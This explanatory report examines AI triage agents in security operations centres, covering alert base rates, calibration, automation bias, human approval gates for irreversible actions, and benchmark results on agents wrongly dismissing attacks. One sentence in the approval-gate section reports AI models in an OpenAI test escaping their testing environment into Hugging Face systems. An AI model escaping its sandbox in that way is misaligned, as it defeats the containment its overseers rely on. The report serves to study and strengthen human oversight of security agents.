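# Over-confident AI escalations in security operations centres: effects on human analysts, and approval gates for irreversible actions

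## How security teams handle alerts and where AI now decides

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. According to *11 Strategies of a World-Class Cybersecurity Operations Center* (2022), a handbook from the American not-for-profit research company MITRE, there are thousands of SOCs, and no two are organised exactly alike. A large company may staff its own, while a small one may hire a contractor. In nearly all SOCs, detection tools add alerts to a queue. An alert is a notice that some activity matches a suspicious pattern, and analysts go through the queue to find the alerts caused by an attacker.

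Companies and researchers now build AI agents to go through that queue too. The mistakes an agent can make, and who they harm, depend on which step it handles, so this section follows a single alert from start to finish.

### One alert, from detection to containment

Suppose a payroll clerk in Manchester signs in to her email at 02:40 from a country where her employer has no staff. The password is correct, but the company has no record of the laptop.

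Engineers decide in advance what counts as suspicious when they write detection rules. One rule might raise an alert whenever any employee logs in from a new country on a new device. Engineers tend to write such rules broadly to avoid missing attacks. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) describes the result as a stream of "benign triggers", alerts in which the rule correctly matches its pattern but the activity is legitimate, which only a check of local circumstances can establish.

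The alert then appears in the log platform, or SIEM (security information and event management). According to *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber security agency, and its partners, a SIEM gathers records from across the network and compares them with a baseline of ordinary activity. Nobody decides anything about the clerk at this stage, but an analyst can now search her 02:40 login and the rest of her account's activity that night in one place.

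A first-tier analyst, often a junior one, opens the alert and makes the first decision on it, which is called triage. The analyst checks whether the clerk is on holiday, whether she uses a service that routes her traffic through another country, and whether the account did anything odd after the login, such as create a rule that forwards her mail to an outside address. The analyst then either closes the alert as benign (a dismissal) or passes it to someone more senior as probably malicious or unresolved (an escalation). Much of this depends on knowledge that no general rule contains. *REFINE* (2026), a paper from the Chinese technology company Baidu and East China Normal University, attributes the difficulty of automating triage to this knowledge, which differs between organisations and keeps changing. It includes which machines matter, what the business is doing this month, how the team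 has handled similar alerts and how much risk it tolerates.

If the alert is escalated, a second-tier analyst works out what an intruder has done since getting in, by reconstructing the account's activity and looking for the same foreign address elsewhere. This analyst decides whether the organisation has an incident. In the usual division of labour, as described by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026) in *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, the most experienced analysts form the third tier. They handle major incidents and spend their remaining time on forensic work and on hunting for attackers that no alert has revealed.

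The last step is containment, which means limiting an attack by, for example, disabling the account, isolating a machine from the network or blocking an address. Disabling the clerk's account would stop an intruder but also lock out the clerk, possibly on the morning payroll is due. Who may order containment varies between centres, so MITRE advises having a charter, signed by executives, that defines the SOC's authority, and writing down response steps and escalation paths before an incident. A night-shift analyst might be allowed to lock one clerk's account but have to call a manager before taking the payment server offline.

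### Two errors and who pays for them

Triage can go wrong in two ways. The analyst can escalate a harmless login, such as one by a clerk on holiday (a false escalation), or close one by a thief (a wrong dismissal).

A false escalation burdens the people inside the SOC. A more senior analyst spends time on it, the real attack further down the queue waits a little longer, and somebody may ring the clerk at three in the morning. The harm is small and visible, and the recipient soon knows that the escalation was unnecessary. A wrong dismissal harms the organisation and the people whose data it holds. Tsegai and colleagues point out that a closed alert may receive no further review, so the attack carries on and the analyst who closed the alert may never learn of the mistake.

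That asymmetry gives everyone who designs triage a reason to favour escalation when in doubt. *CORTEX* (2025) presents a triage system of several cooperating agents that explicitly follows this rule. If any one of its lines of investigation ends in escalation, the overall verdict is "actionable". This caution is sensible for any single alert, but over a whole day of alerts it adds to the workload of the analysts who receive them.

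Four measures describe how well triage is going, and they are easy to confuse.

The base rate, the share of alerts that come from real attacks, is tiny in working security centres. Ndichu and colleagues cite a measurement from one large centre where about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a real attack. Test sets have much higher base rates. Tsegai and colleagues tested triage agents on a sample from four days of replayed computer records, in which 225 of the 1,247 alerts were attack alerts, a base rate of 18%. Applying a score measured at 18% to a queue with a base rate of 0.01% requires care.

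Precision is the share of escalated alerts that are real attacks, and recall is the share of real attacks that get escalated. In an invented example, an agent receives 1,000 alerts in a day, ten of them from attacks. It escalates 40 alerts, eight of them from attacks. Its recall is 80%, because it caught eight of the ten. Its precision is 20%, so four out of five escalations waste an analyst's time. Its escalation rate, the share of all alerts that reach a human, is 4%. If it escalated everything, recall would rise to 100% and precision would fall to the base rate of 1%. An agent can always reach high recall by escalating more alerts, so high recall alone proves very little about how well it identifies attacks.

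An agent is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Verdicts given with 90% confidence should be correct about nine times in ten, and an agent is over-confident if they are correct less often than that. Calibration differs from accuracy, so an agent that is right only 60% of the time is still calibrated if it reports 60% confidence. In the invented day above, an agent that labelled each of its 40 escalations "90% likely malicious" would be badly over-confident, since only 20% of them were malicious. An agent can also be over-confident when it dismisses alerts, which is harder to notice. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* (2026), written for heads of security, includes calibration among its questions for vendors, on the grounds that clear signals of uncertainty are needed "to avoid false confidence and inappropriate response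 actions".

### Playbooks and triage agents

SOCs automated parts of this work long before language models. They usually use a SOAR (security orchestration, automation and response) platform, which runs playbooks. A playbook is a sequence of steps that people set in advance for a given type of event. For the clerk's login, it might look up the foreign address in a list of known bad ones, check whether the device is on the company's register, open a ticket and, if both checks fail, lock the account. It does the same thing every time. The Australian Signals Directorate warns that a badly configured platform can mistake ordinary behaviour for an attack and disrupt services by isolating its source. When that happens, someone can usually find the step that went wrong.

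Statistical detection methods are more flexible than playbooks in what they recognise, but not in how they investigate. Tsegai and colleagues note that designers fix the procedure in advance for systems that score unusual log activity or trace chains of cause and effect between events, and that these systems cannot decide what else to look for if the evidence is insufficient.

A triage agent is an AI system, usually built on a language model, that receives an alert, chooses a search, uses the result to choose the next one, and ends with a verdict and written reasons. For the clerk's login, it might check her past locations, find nothing useful, then check her mailbox settings and find the forwarding rule. It could run quite different searches for another alert from the same detection rule. The written reasons are a large part of the appeal, since an analyst can inspect them and overrule the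 verdict.

In practice, playbooks and agents overlap. In *CORTEX*, one agent routes the alert to a suitable workflow, others query company systems following that workflow's playbooks, and a final agent checks the evidence and writes the report. Using a language model also does not by itself solve the problem of rules going stale. *REFINE* treats fixed prompts as no better than fixed rules in this respect, and proposes continually revising the agent's written instructions based on analysts' decisions.

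Using an agent changes the kind of trust involved. TechRadar's *Trust and judgement*, an opinion piece by an adviser at the security software company Splunk, describes approving an agent as delegating judgement, whereas approving a script meant accepting a known set of steps. Splunk has an interest in the subject, but the distinction seems right. The piece also notes that named people, usually the head of security, remain responsible after the delegation.

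### What an agent may be allowed to do

An agent may have the power to escalate alerts, dismiss them and act on them. Organisations can grant these powers separately, but discussions of "autonomous" SOCs often treat them as one.

*Escalating* an alert directly uses only analysts' attention. *Dismissing* alerts makes an agent worth buying, because a queue shrinks only when alerts are closed, but it can also let an attack through unseen. *Acting* means carrying out containment, which can disrupt people who have done nothing wrong.

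The prototype agent in *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) either escalates an alert or closes it, and gives a rationale. It cannot take further action, because the controls around it permit only read-only operations, and they log every decision. The test used six synthetic alerts, too few to estimate error rates. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) proposes giving AI the power to act in stages. At the first level, the AI recommends isolating a machine or locking an account, and a second-tier analyst must approve. At the second, it carries out predefined actions for moderate-risk events once an analyst has confirmed them. At the third, it runs playbooks for low-risk incidents on its own and sends only ambiguous or critical cases to a human. This third level hands over more than the power to act, because someone or something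 has to judge which cases are ambiguous.

Microsoft uses a hypothetical attack, similar to the clerk's case, to describe how its own products should work. Someone tries to steal credentials. Built-in defences lock the account and isolate the device within seconds, while an AI agent separately gathers related activity from email, identity and cloud records. By the time an analyst opens the queue, the "noise" has gone, which means software has already dismissed a great many alerts. In this example, the built-in defences have the power to act, rather than the agent.

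### The claim, and the proposed counter

The worry about triage agents is that they escalate too much and sound too sure, and that this makes analysts worse at their jobs. This is hard to test as stated because it combines two claims, either of which could be true without the other.

One concerns volume and holds that as escalations rise, most of them false, they use up analysts' attention, so that analysts leave more alerts unexamined, respond later or misjudge more of the ones they do examine. This is usually called alert fatigue. Ndichu and colleagues measure it by the share of alerts on which nobody reaches a decision, the share of benign alerts that analysts label malicious, and the loss of accuracy over a shift, ΔQ(t) = Q(0) − Q(t), where Q(0) is the analyst's accuracy at the start and Q(t) the accuracy after time t. Fatigue sets in when any of these passes the limit that the particular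 centre can tolerate. Accuracy also falls over a long shift whatever the number of escalations, so a test of whether escalations cause the decline has to vary their number and hold the hours fixed. The research that Ndichu and colleagues cite for the decline in accuracy relies on analysts' perceptions, which is a good reason to look for experiments.

The other claim is that, given the same evidence, analysts will accept the same wrong verdict more often when the agent presents it as near certain. This is a form of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's verdict without checking it or despite contrary evidence. The claim fails if analysts ignore the confidence figure or learn to discount it. Over-confidence is a separate fault from excessive alert volume, since a perfectly calibrated agent could still escalate more alerts than a team can handle, and a very over-confident one might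 escalate only three a day.

Neither claim is very useful without a comparison. Alert fatigue predates AI agents, and the detection rules that feed them already produce more alerts than people can read. The Australian Signals Directorate describes a possible SOC in which AI-assisted triage suppresses false alarms, relieves overload and gradually earns the organisation's confidence. If so, an agent with mediocre precision may still leave analysts better off than they were with the unfiltered queue. But the same document lists over-reliance and "oversight fatigue" among the risks of using AI, and it is not obvious how a team that has learned to trust a platform can avoid trusting it too much.

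The most common proposed safeguard is an approval gate, a point in an automated workflow where a proposed action waits until an authorised person approves or rejects it. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with the cyber security agencies of the United States, Britain, Canada and New Zealand, recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are difficult to reverse, such as resetting systems or deleting critical records. It adds that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when approval is necessary. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the call for approval points in July, after AI models in an OpenAI test had got out of their testing environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

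Official advice is less clear about which actions need approval. *Opportunities for AI in cyber defence* asks for approval of "high impact or state-changing actions" but also allows autonomous actions that are narrow, pre-approved and reversible. Locking the clerk's account seems to fit both descriptions, because it changes the state of a system but an administrator can undo it in a minute. The narrower version of the proposal requires approval only for irreversible actions, meaning those whose effects nobody can undo with acceptable effort or expense, even if the technical setting can be restored. By that definition, a locked account is usually reversible, but a payroll missed because of the lock may not be.

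Wherever an organisation draws the line, the gate controls actions and does not reduce the number of escalations. If the agent escalates 300 foreign logins in a week and proposes to disable no accounts, the gate is not used and analysts still have 300 logins to read. If it proposes to disable the account behind each one, they also have 300 approval requests. A login that the agent wrongly dismisses leads to no proposed action, so it never reaches the gate. An organisation could require approval for dismissals too, but then a person would have to review every alert, which is the work it bought the agent to take over.

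## Why volume and stated confidence could weaken judgement

An agent that escalates too much and sounds too sure could make analysts worse at their jobs in at least four ways. The team may run out of time before anyone opens the alert that matters, or it may get through the whole queue by spending less time on each alert. After enough false escalations, analysts may stop believing any of them, which is what people often mean by alert fatigue. They may also accept the agent's verdicts without checking them, which is automation bias.

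Each of these would leave a different trace.

| What happens | Real attacks that the agent escalated | False escalations | What a researcher would see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analysts run out of time | Some stay unread | Some stay unread | A growing backlog, with normal accuracy on the alerts that analysts do read |
| Analysts hurry | Analysts misjudge more of them | Analysts misjudge more of them | Fewer minutes per alert, and more errors of both kinds |
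| Analysts stop believing the agent | Analysts dismiss them | Analysts dismiss them, correctly | Errors that lean towards dismissal |
| Analysts accept verdicts unchecked | Analysts confirm them, correctly | Analysts treat them as attacks | Agreement with the agent that stays high when the agent is wrong |

Disbelief and unchecked acceptance lead to opposite errors. Suppose the agent escalates fifty foreign logins, forty-nine by employees on holiday and one by a thief. Analysts who no longer believe the agent close all fifty escalations and miss the thief. Those who accept its verdicts unchecked lock all fifty accounts, which stops the thief but also shuts out forty-nine colleagues. So an experiment in which false alarms taught people to ignore warnings does not show that a confident agent makes people credulous, and if anything is evidence against that for the people and system tested.

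A count of missed attacks cannot distinguish disbelief from automation bias either, because both can cause misses. With automation bias, the agent may dismiss the thief's login and the analyst may accept the dismissal without checking it. Human-factors researchers call this an omission error, in which nobody notices a problem because the machine did not flag it. A commission error means following a machine's wrong advice, such as locking an innocent clerk's account. Telling disbelief from automation bias requires knowing whether the agent escalated or dismissed the missed attack.

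### Why most escalations are false

Both the overload and the disbelief depend on precision, which follows from three numbers: the base rate *b*, the recall *r*, and the false-escalation rate *f*, which is the share of benign alerts that the agent escalates. Out of *N* alerts, *N* × *b* are attacks, and the agent escalates *N* × *b* × *r* of them. The remaining *N* × (1 − *b*) are benign, and it escalates *N* × (1 − *b*) × *f* of those. Divide the real escalations by all escalations and *N* cancels:

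precision = (*b* × *r*) / (*b* × *r* + (1 − *b*) × *f*)

When attacks are rare, even an agent that catches most of them and escalates few benign alerts can produce mostly false escalations, as Bayes' theorem shows. In a hypothetical centre that receives 10,000 alerts a day, ten come from attacks. The agent escalates 95% of the attack alerts (its recall) and 2% of the benign ones. On an average day it escalates 9.5 real attacks and about 200 benign alerts, so only about 4.5% of its escalations are real attacks (its precision).

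Raising recall to 100% would lift precision only to 4.8%, because the agent escalates 2% of benign alerts, and benign alerts outnumber real ones by about a thousand to one. For half the escalations to be real, the agent could escalate only about one benign alert in 1,050.

The base rate matters just as much. At the 0.01% that Ndichu and colleagues cite for one large centre, the same agent would have a precision of under 0.5%. On Tsegai and colleagues' test sample, where 18% of the alerts were attack alerts, its precision would be 91%. A vendor could therefore honestly advertise 91% precision for an agent that achieves only 4.5% in a customer's queue.

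In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, Axelsson (2000) imagined a small site that produces a million log records a day and suffers two intrusions, each touching about ten records. Even a detector that catches every intrusion would need a false alarm rate of about one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and he thought nobody would then care when the alarm went off.

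Axelsson also believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore all alarms if their precision was low, even at a site with so few alarms that the officer had time to investigate every one. He supported this with research on power stations, paper mills and large ships, and noted that nobody had yet run an experiment on it in computer security.

"False alarm rate" has two meanings in these works. Axelsson uses it for the share of harmless events that set off an alarm (*f* above), while *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) uses it for the share of alarms that are false, which is one minus precision. The invented centre has a false alarm rate of 2% in Axelsson's sense and 95.5% in the experiment's.

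### When the hours run out

At 20 minutes each, 209 escalations take about 70 hours to investigate. Suppose the centre has four analysts with seven and a half hours each, or 30 hours in total. At 20 minutes per escalation, they can investigate 90, or 43%. If they work through the escalations in no particular order, they will investigate about four of the 9.5 real attacks. The agent's recall is 95%, but the combined recall of the agent and the analysts is at most 41%. Testing the agent alone would not reveal this drop.

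Unread escalations pile up at 119 a day, or nearly 600 over a five-day week, so the team will abandon some of them whether or not anybody decides to.

Alternatively, the analysts can read every alert and spend 8.6 minutes on each. How much this harms detection depends on how fast accuracy falls when time is short, which can't be calculated from these figures. Hurrying catches more attacks than skipping alerts as long as an analyst with 8.6 minutes recognises more than 43% of the attacks that an analyst with 20 minutes would. Analysts seem likely to manage that if most alerts can be settled by one or two checks, such as whether the clerk is on holiday, but they may not when an intruder has taken care to look ordinary.

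The agent would not need to be very accurate to end the overload. If it escalated 0.8% of benign alerts instead of 2%, it would produce about 90 escalations a day, which this team can handle. But almost nine in ten of them would still be false. If false escalations lead analysts to disbelieve the agent, they would probably still disbelieve it after the backlog had gone. Hiring more analysts could also clear the backlog, but it probably wouldn't remove the disbelief either.

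### Sorting the queue by confidence

A team that can read only 90 of its 209 escalations has to choose which ones, and the obvious way is to sort them by the agent's stated confidence. Over-confidence alone doesn't affect this ranking. If the agent reports 90% where it should report 30%, and 60% where it should report 10%, the order stays the same. But if the agent is more over-confident about some kinds of alert than about others, sorting by confidence can put escalations in the wrong order.

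Suppose 119 of the 209 escalations are foreign logins, and on average two of these are real attacks. The other 90 concern new rules that forward mail to outside addresses, and on average 7.5 of these are real attacks. An agent with calibrated scores would rank the forwarding rules first, because they are about five times as likely to be attacks. The analysts would read all 90 and could catch 7.5 of the day's 9.5 escalated attacks.

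Now suppose the agent labels the logins 95% likely to be malicious and the forwarding rules 80%. Both figures are far too high, but the one for logins is further off. The analysts spend the whole day on logins and find about 1.5 attacks. Checking the queue in random order would have turned up about four. The next day's logins join the 29 that nobody reached, so no analyst ever opens a forwarding rule.

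The agent's recall, precision and number of escalations are the same in all of these cases, so those measures would not reveal the problem. Calibration measured over the whole queue might not reveal it either, unless someone broke it down by alert type.

A cruder form of over-confidence causes milder harm. If the agent reports 99% confidence in every escalation, analysts cannot use confidence to sort them and go back to handling them in order of arrival.

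### Where to draw the line between escalating and closing

Before anyone sorts a queue, the agent has to decide what goes into it. Let *p* be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, C_miss the cost of dismissing a real attack, and C_false the cost of escalating a benign alert. Closing the alert has an expected cost of *p* × C_miss. Escalating it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) × C_false. Escalation is cheaper when

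*p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If a missed attack is ten times as bad as a false escalation, an agent should escalate whenever the probability of an attack is above 1/11, or 9.1%. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two errors are equally bad.

The rule works only if the agent's probabilities are well calibrated. Suppose that its stated probabilities for borderline alerts are five times too high. When it gives an alert a 9.1% chance of being an attack, the true chance is then only 1.8%. The centre intends to treat a missed attack as ten times as bad as a false escalation, but in effect it treats it as 54 times as bad, and its analysts have more escalations to review as a result.

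Suppose instead that the stated probabilities are five times too low. The effective threshold rises to 45%, and the centre behaves as though a missed attack were only 1.2 times as bad as a false escalation. An alert with a 40% chance of being an attack appears as 8%, so the agent closes it. If a false escalation counts as a loss of one unit, closing that alert has an expected loss of four units, compared with 0.6 for escalating it. Here the agent is over-confident in dismissing the alert, and no analyst sees it.

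Even when the probabilities are right, the rule can escalate more alerts than analysts have time to review. If a false escalation costs £20 of an analyst's time and a missed attack costs £100,000, the threshold is 0.02%. The average alert in the invented centre has a 0.1% chance of being an attack, so an agent that could not tell alerts apart would have to escalate every one. At 20 minutes each, that would take more than 3,300 hours of work a day. The rule assumes that the centre can always buy more analyst time at £20 per escalation. When the hours are fixed, each escalation keeps the analyst from opening another alert, so a centre with time for 90 should escalate the 90 alerts most likely to be attacks, regardless of the threshold.

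*Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* describes a related problem for the people who receive alerts. When attackers are a tiny share of users, acting on every signal is costly, but ignoring the signals makes the detection system useless. The paper proposes waiting-time policies for responding to signals.

### A simulation of misleading confidence

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, tried to measure what happens when the confidence shown to analysts is unrelated to the consequences of their errors. They used UNSW-NB15, a public dataset of network connections labelled benign or malicious, and treated each connection as an alert. Two standard statistical methods, logistic regression and random forest, estimated the probability that each alert was an attack.

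The researchers then applied three rules to represent analysts looking at three different screens. In the baseline, analysts see only a label and escalate at a probability of 0.5 or more. In the "misaligned" condition, they see raw confidence scores and escalate at 0.7 or more. In the "aligned" condition, they see recalibrated probabilities and escalate at 0.0909 or more, the threshold for a cost ratio of ten to one. The total cost is ten units for each missed attack and one for each false escalation.

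| Method | Rule | Missed attacks | False escalations | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | Baseline, 0.5 | 23,693 | 12,959 | 249,889 |
| Logistic regression | Misaligned, 0.7 | 32,490 | 9,285 | 334,185 |
| Logistic regression | Aligned, 0.0909 | 2,286 | 20,396 | 43,256 |
| Random forest | Baseline, 0.5 | 27,400 | 12,034 | 286,034 |
| Random forest | Misaligned, 0.7 | 27,509 | 7,681 | 282,771 |
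| Random forest | Aligned, 0.0909 | 77 | 18,007 | 18,777 |

Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.7 raised the number of missed attacks by 37% for logistic regression, but by only 109, or 0.4%, for random forest. Random forest's false escalations fell by more than a third, and its total cost went down slightly. The results differed because logistic regression had given 8,797 attacks a probability between 0.5 and 0.7, while random forest had given 109 attacks a probability in that range. Chowdhury and Tanvir present the pattern as holding whatever the model, but their table doesn't support this for the stricter threshold.

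The aligned rule did far better on their measure with both methods. But it changed both the calibration and the threshold, so the simulation can't show how much each contributed. With or without calibration, a threshold of 9% will catch many attacks that a threshold of 50% lets through. The rule also has a safeguard that escalates uncertain alerts, defined as those with a probability between 0.45 and 0.55, but it never changes a decision because the rule already escalates every alert above 0.0909. The cost formula counts each false escalation as one unit, however long the queue is. At 20 minutes each, the 20,396 false escalations under logistic regression would take about 6,800 hours.

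The simulation involved no analysts and assumed that people who see raw confidence scores will require 0.7 before they escalate. Chowdhury and Tanvir designed a study to test this, in which 25 graduate students and 15 practitioners would judge the same alerts on all three screens, but left it for future work because of limited resources and the need for ethics approval. Their simulation shows that a stricter threshold can worsen results. It is still unclear whether seeing a confidence score leads analysts to adopt a stricter threshold, or whether it leads them to accept wrong verdicts, which the simulation did not model.

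### What false alarms do to belief

The best-developed research on how people respond to unreliable alarms comes from outside security. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* summarises experiments in which researchers told operators that an alarm system was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. The operators complied with its alarms at roughly those rates. Analysts who did the same in the invented centre would act on nine or ten escalations a day. If they chose those escalations at random, they would catch about three of the 66 real attacks that the agent escalated each week.

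Operators in these experiments investigated alarms more often when they knew the system was unreliable, which slowed their responses. When the system gave them too little information to check its alarms, they tended towards obeying all of them or ignoring all of them.

This suggests that disbelief and automation bias may share a cause, because both are ways of getting through a queue when checking is too hard. A triage agent that sets out its evidence should protect against both by making checking easier. But an analyst with 8.6 minutes may not have time to use the evidence, and could still end up trusting or dismissing escalations without checking them.

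It is harder to predict which extreme analysts would choose. False escalations come to light more easily than wrong dismissals, so analysts might grow sceptical of an agent's escalations but keep trusting its dismissals, which would be the worst combination. This is a guess based on how feedback works in a SOC, and it would need testing.

Any such test has to report errors by type, because overall accuracy can hide missed attacks. In the invented centre, an analyst who closes every escalation unread is right 95.5% of the time but misses every attack. Accepting every escalation would catch every attack that the agent passed on, but the analyst would be right only 4.5% of the time.

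*A Controlled Experiment* also tested the effect of false alarms on security work, using simulated login alerts. People who received more false alarms were slower but not significantly worse at recognising attacks. Most research on automation bias comes from aviation and medicine. In one aviation experiment, every pilot who received a false automated instruction to shut down an engine obeyed it, although they insisted in an interview that they would not have done so. People's own reports of how much they trust a machine may therefore be a poor guide to their behaviour.

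### Rare attacks and long watches

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. Sawyer and Hancock (2018), in *Hacking The Human*, gave participants a simulated clerical job with 300 emails, of which 1%, 5% or 20% were attacks. The attacks were significantly more likely to succeed at the 1% rate. Sawyer and Hancock call the implication a "prevalence paradox", in which people become worse at spotting the remaining attacks as automation stops more of them.

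In triage, the direction of this effect depends on what the software removes. A mail filter blocks attacks, so its users see fewer of them, whereas a triage agent mostly closes benign alerts, so attacks make up a larger share of what analysts see. In the invented centre, attacks are 0.1% of the raw queue and 4.5% of the escalations. They are therefore about 45 times as common on the analyst's screen, even though more than 95% of the escalations are wrong. This is a point in the agent's favour. The same effect is a strong reason not to ask people to recheck the dismissed alerts, because only about one in 19,600 of those is an attack.

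Long spells of watching are a separate worry. In classic wartime research, Norman Mackworth had people watch a pointer move round a blank clock face and press a button when it jumped twice in a row. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023) report in *A review of cyber vigilance tasks for network defense* that correct detections fell by 10% in the first half-hour. Psychologists call this decline the vigilance decrement and have repeatedly found it in other monotonous tasks.

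There is little evidence from security. Guidetti and colleagues found only three experimental tasks that imitate network defence closely enough to study vigilance in it. All three belong to the US Air Force, and Guidetti and colleagues judge them oversimplified. In one, new entries appeared in a traffic log eight or sixteen times a minute, and either 5% or 20% of them were targets. By the end, participants with rare targets and the faster pace were detecting 43.75% of them, compared with around 77.5% in the other three groups. Rarity and speed together therefore reduced detection much more than either did alone.

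Sixteen entries a minute leaves under four seconds for each. An analyst who spends several minutes on an alert, running searches and writing up a decision, is doing different work, and it's not clear that attention fades in the same way. *Human Cognition Through the Lens of Social Engineering Cyberattacks* raises this doubt about office work in general, because many laboratory vigilance tasks are boring and undemanding.

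A newer, more realistic test gave mixed results. Guidetti, Speelman and Bouhlas (2023), in *The WACDT, a modern vigilance task for network defense*, spread a simulated security console over three monitors. Performance improved over time when the task stayed at its hardest setting, but declined when the task started easy and became harder. Half an hour at a screen evidently doesn't always wear people down.

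### What automation leaves for people to do

The harms described so far come from an agent that escalates too much. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) gives a reason to worry also about an agent that rarely needs help. Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and similar processes, with some examples from aircraft cockpits. Her paper argues from other people's studies, and she did not test security work.

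Bainbridge starts with designers who automate a process because they regard the operator as unreliable. They automate what they can and leave the operator with the rest, an arbitrary collection of tasks that includes watching the machine. Citing Mackworth, she argues that even a highly motivated person can keep watching a source for only about half an hour if very little happens on it.

Even an alert operator cannot check the computer's decisions as they happen, because the company installed it to decide faster than a person and take more into account. At best the operator can judge whether the decisions look acceptable. Bainbridge writes that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". If the company brought the computer in because human judgement was inadequate, it is odd to rely on that judgement to decide when to overrule the computer.

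The argument does not fully apply to triage. An analyst can reopen an alert an hour later and look at the same log entries, which the operator of an overheating reactor cannot do. A triage agent also sets out its reasons in writing, which partly meets Bainbridge's condition that a computer under human supervision should decide by methods, and at a speed, that the person can follow. But checking those reasons adds work, and Bainbridge mentions an experiment in which people did worse with a computer's help because they still made the decisions themselves and had to check the computer as well.

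Bainbridge's point about skill seems to carry over better. People retrieve knowledge easily only if they use it often, and they build it up by acting and seeing the results. Bainbridge feared that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation would not have those skills. If an agent closes the routine alerts, junior analysts still get the hard cases but lose the ones that would have taught them what normal activity looks like.

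*An Empirical Study of Factors Impacting Cyber Security Analyst Performance* (Roden, Layman and colleagues, 2019) draws on an experiment and on experience of the work. It suggests that analysts grow comfortable with many false alarms, because these reinforce what normal activity looks like and make the abnormal stand out. This is a belief, like Axelsson's, and the two are hard to reconcile. If the paper is right, some of the false alerts that an agent clears were helping analysts recognise abnormal activity, and an hour-long experiment would be too short to show the effect of losing them.

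## What tests of triage agents show about their errors

Researchers can measure whether agents escalate too much and too confidently by giving them alerts whose true cause is known and counting each kind of error. The results so far are mixed. In ALERT-BENCH, a test published in October 2026, agents mostly erred by dismissing attacks. In other tests, a different model or different instructions led to many false escalations.

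### Five ways of investigating the same alerts

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH from public recordings of activity on a company network, with labels marking the events that belong to an attack. They replayed four days of records through a SIEM, whose detection rules raised the alerts. An agent starts with only one alert and cannot see the labels. It can search the SIEM for related alerts, events involving a particular user or address, and unusual spikes, and it must finish by escalating or dismissing the alert.

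Five methods each handled the same 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from the attack, using GPT-4.1, a model that OpenAI released in April 2025:

- Direct-Prompt makes up to three searches and gives a verdict.
- ReAct uses each result to choose the next search, up to a limit of five.
- Self-Consistency runs three ReAct investigations and takes the majority verdict.
- Self-Refine investigates, then criticises and revises its own verdict.
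- Chain-of-Verification (CoVe) investigates, then writes and answers checking questions before revising its verdict.

With this model and these alerts, the main error was dismissing real attacks. Direct-Prompt, the simplest method, did best, dismissing 91 of the 225 attack alerts (40.4%), while CoVe dismissed 70.2%. The five methods sent analysts between 8.5% and 14.0% of all alerts, whereas a perfect agent would have sent 18%. Direct-Prompt's published scores imply that it escalated only one of the 1,022 benign alerts.

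Most of the attacks that any one method missed were caught by another. Together, the five methods escalated 199 of the 225 attack alerts (88%), but no single method escalated more than 60%. Extra computation didn't help CoVe, which processed more than six times as much text per alert as Direct-Prompt but caught half as many attacks.

The narrow range of attacks greatly limits what these figures show. Two detection rules for web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no benign ones, so a single line of code that escalated everything from those rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false escalations. The agents did not know this, so their misses still count. But nearly all the attack alerts recorded an outsider noisily probing a website for hidden pages and weak spots. Only two recorded an intruder gaining greater privileges, so the test reveals little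 about how often an agent would miss someone who has already got in. GPT-4.1 was also about 18 months old when the paper came out, so its results do not show what current models can do.

### Empty searches and second thoughts

ALERT-BENCH's record of how the agents went wrong may be its more lasting contribution. Tsegai and colleagues kept transcripts of all 6,235 investigations and looked for patterns in them.

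The agents dismissed attack alerts more often when their searches found nothing. ReAct dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, compared with 30.3% when at least one did. For Direct-Prompt, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The agents were treating an empty result as a sign that the alert was harmless, but it shows only that a particular search found nothing. An agent that searches for the payroll clerk's foreign address in the wrong hour will get an empty result even if a thief is using that address.

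Across the five methods, agents dismissed 1,148 alerts after investigations that found no records. Of these alerts, 211 (18.4%) came from attacks, almost exactly the same share as in the whole sample, so finding nothing gave the agents no good reason to think an alert was harmless. Most of these dismissals were still correct, because most alerts are benign.

Searching for longer did not fix this. ReAct escalated 86.5% of attack alerts when none of its searches came back empty, but only 11.9% after two empty results. Alerts that are harder to investigate may produce both more empty searches and more errors, and the researchers did not vary the search results to rule this out. They did find that for benign alerts, having no records changed the dismissal rate by at most 2.8 percentage points.

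Self-review also increased errors. Self-Refine changed 95 verdicts on reflection, correcting 16 and making 79 correct ones wrong. In 74 of the 95 cases, it had found no new records and had only reinterpreted those it already had. Its false escalations rose from 8 to 65, and the published scores imply that it caught fewer attacks, 110 instead of 116.

CoVe's checking questions corrected 25 verdicts but made 132 correct ones wrong. The number of attack alerts it caught fell from 121 to 67, and by the same arithmetic its false escalations rose from about 16 to about 69. For these two methods, a verdict that the agent had double-checked was less likely to be right, though it would probably look more trustworthy to an analyst.

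The agents also investigated no more before dismissing alerts than before escalating them. On average, ReAct made 0.92 successful searches before dismissing an alert and 1.24 before escalating one. Three of the other methods also made fewer successful searches before dismissals.

### Making dismissal harder

Tsegai and colleagues designed a system called AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis) to correct these faults. It works as follows:

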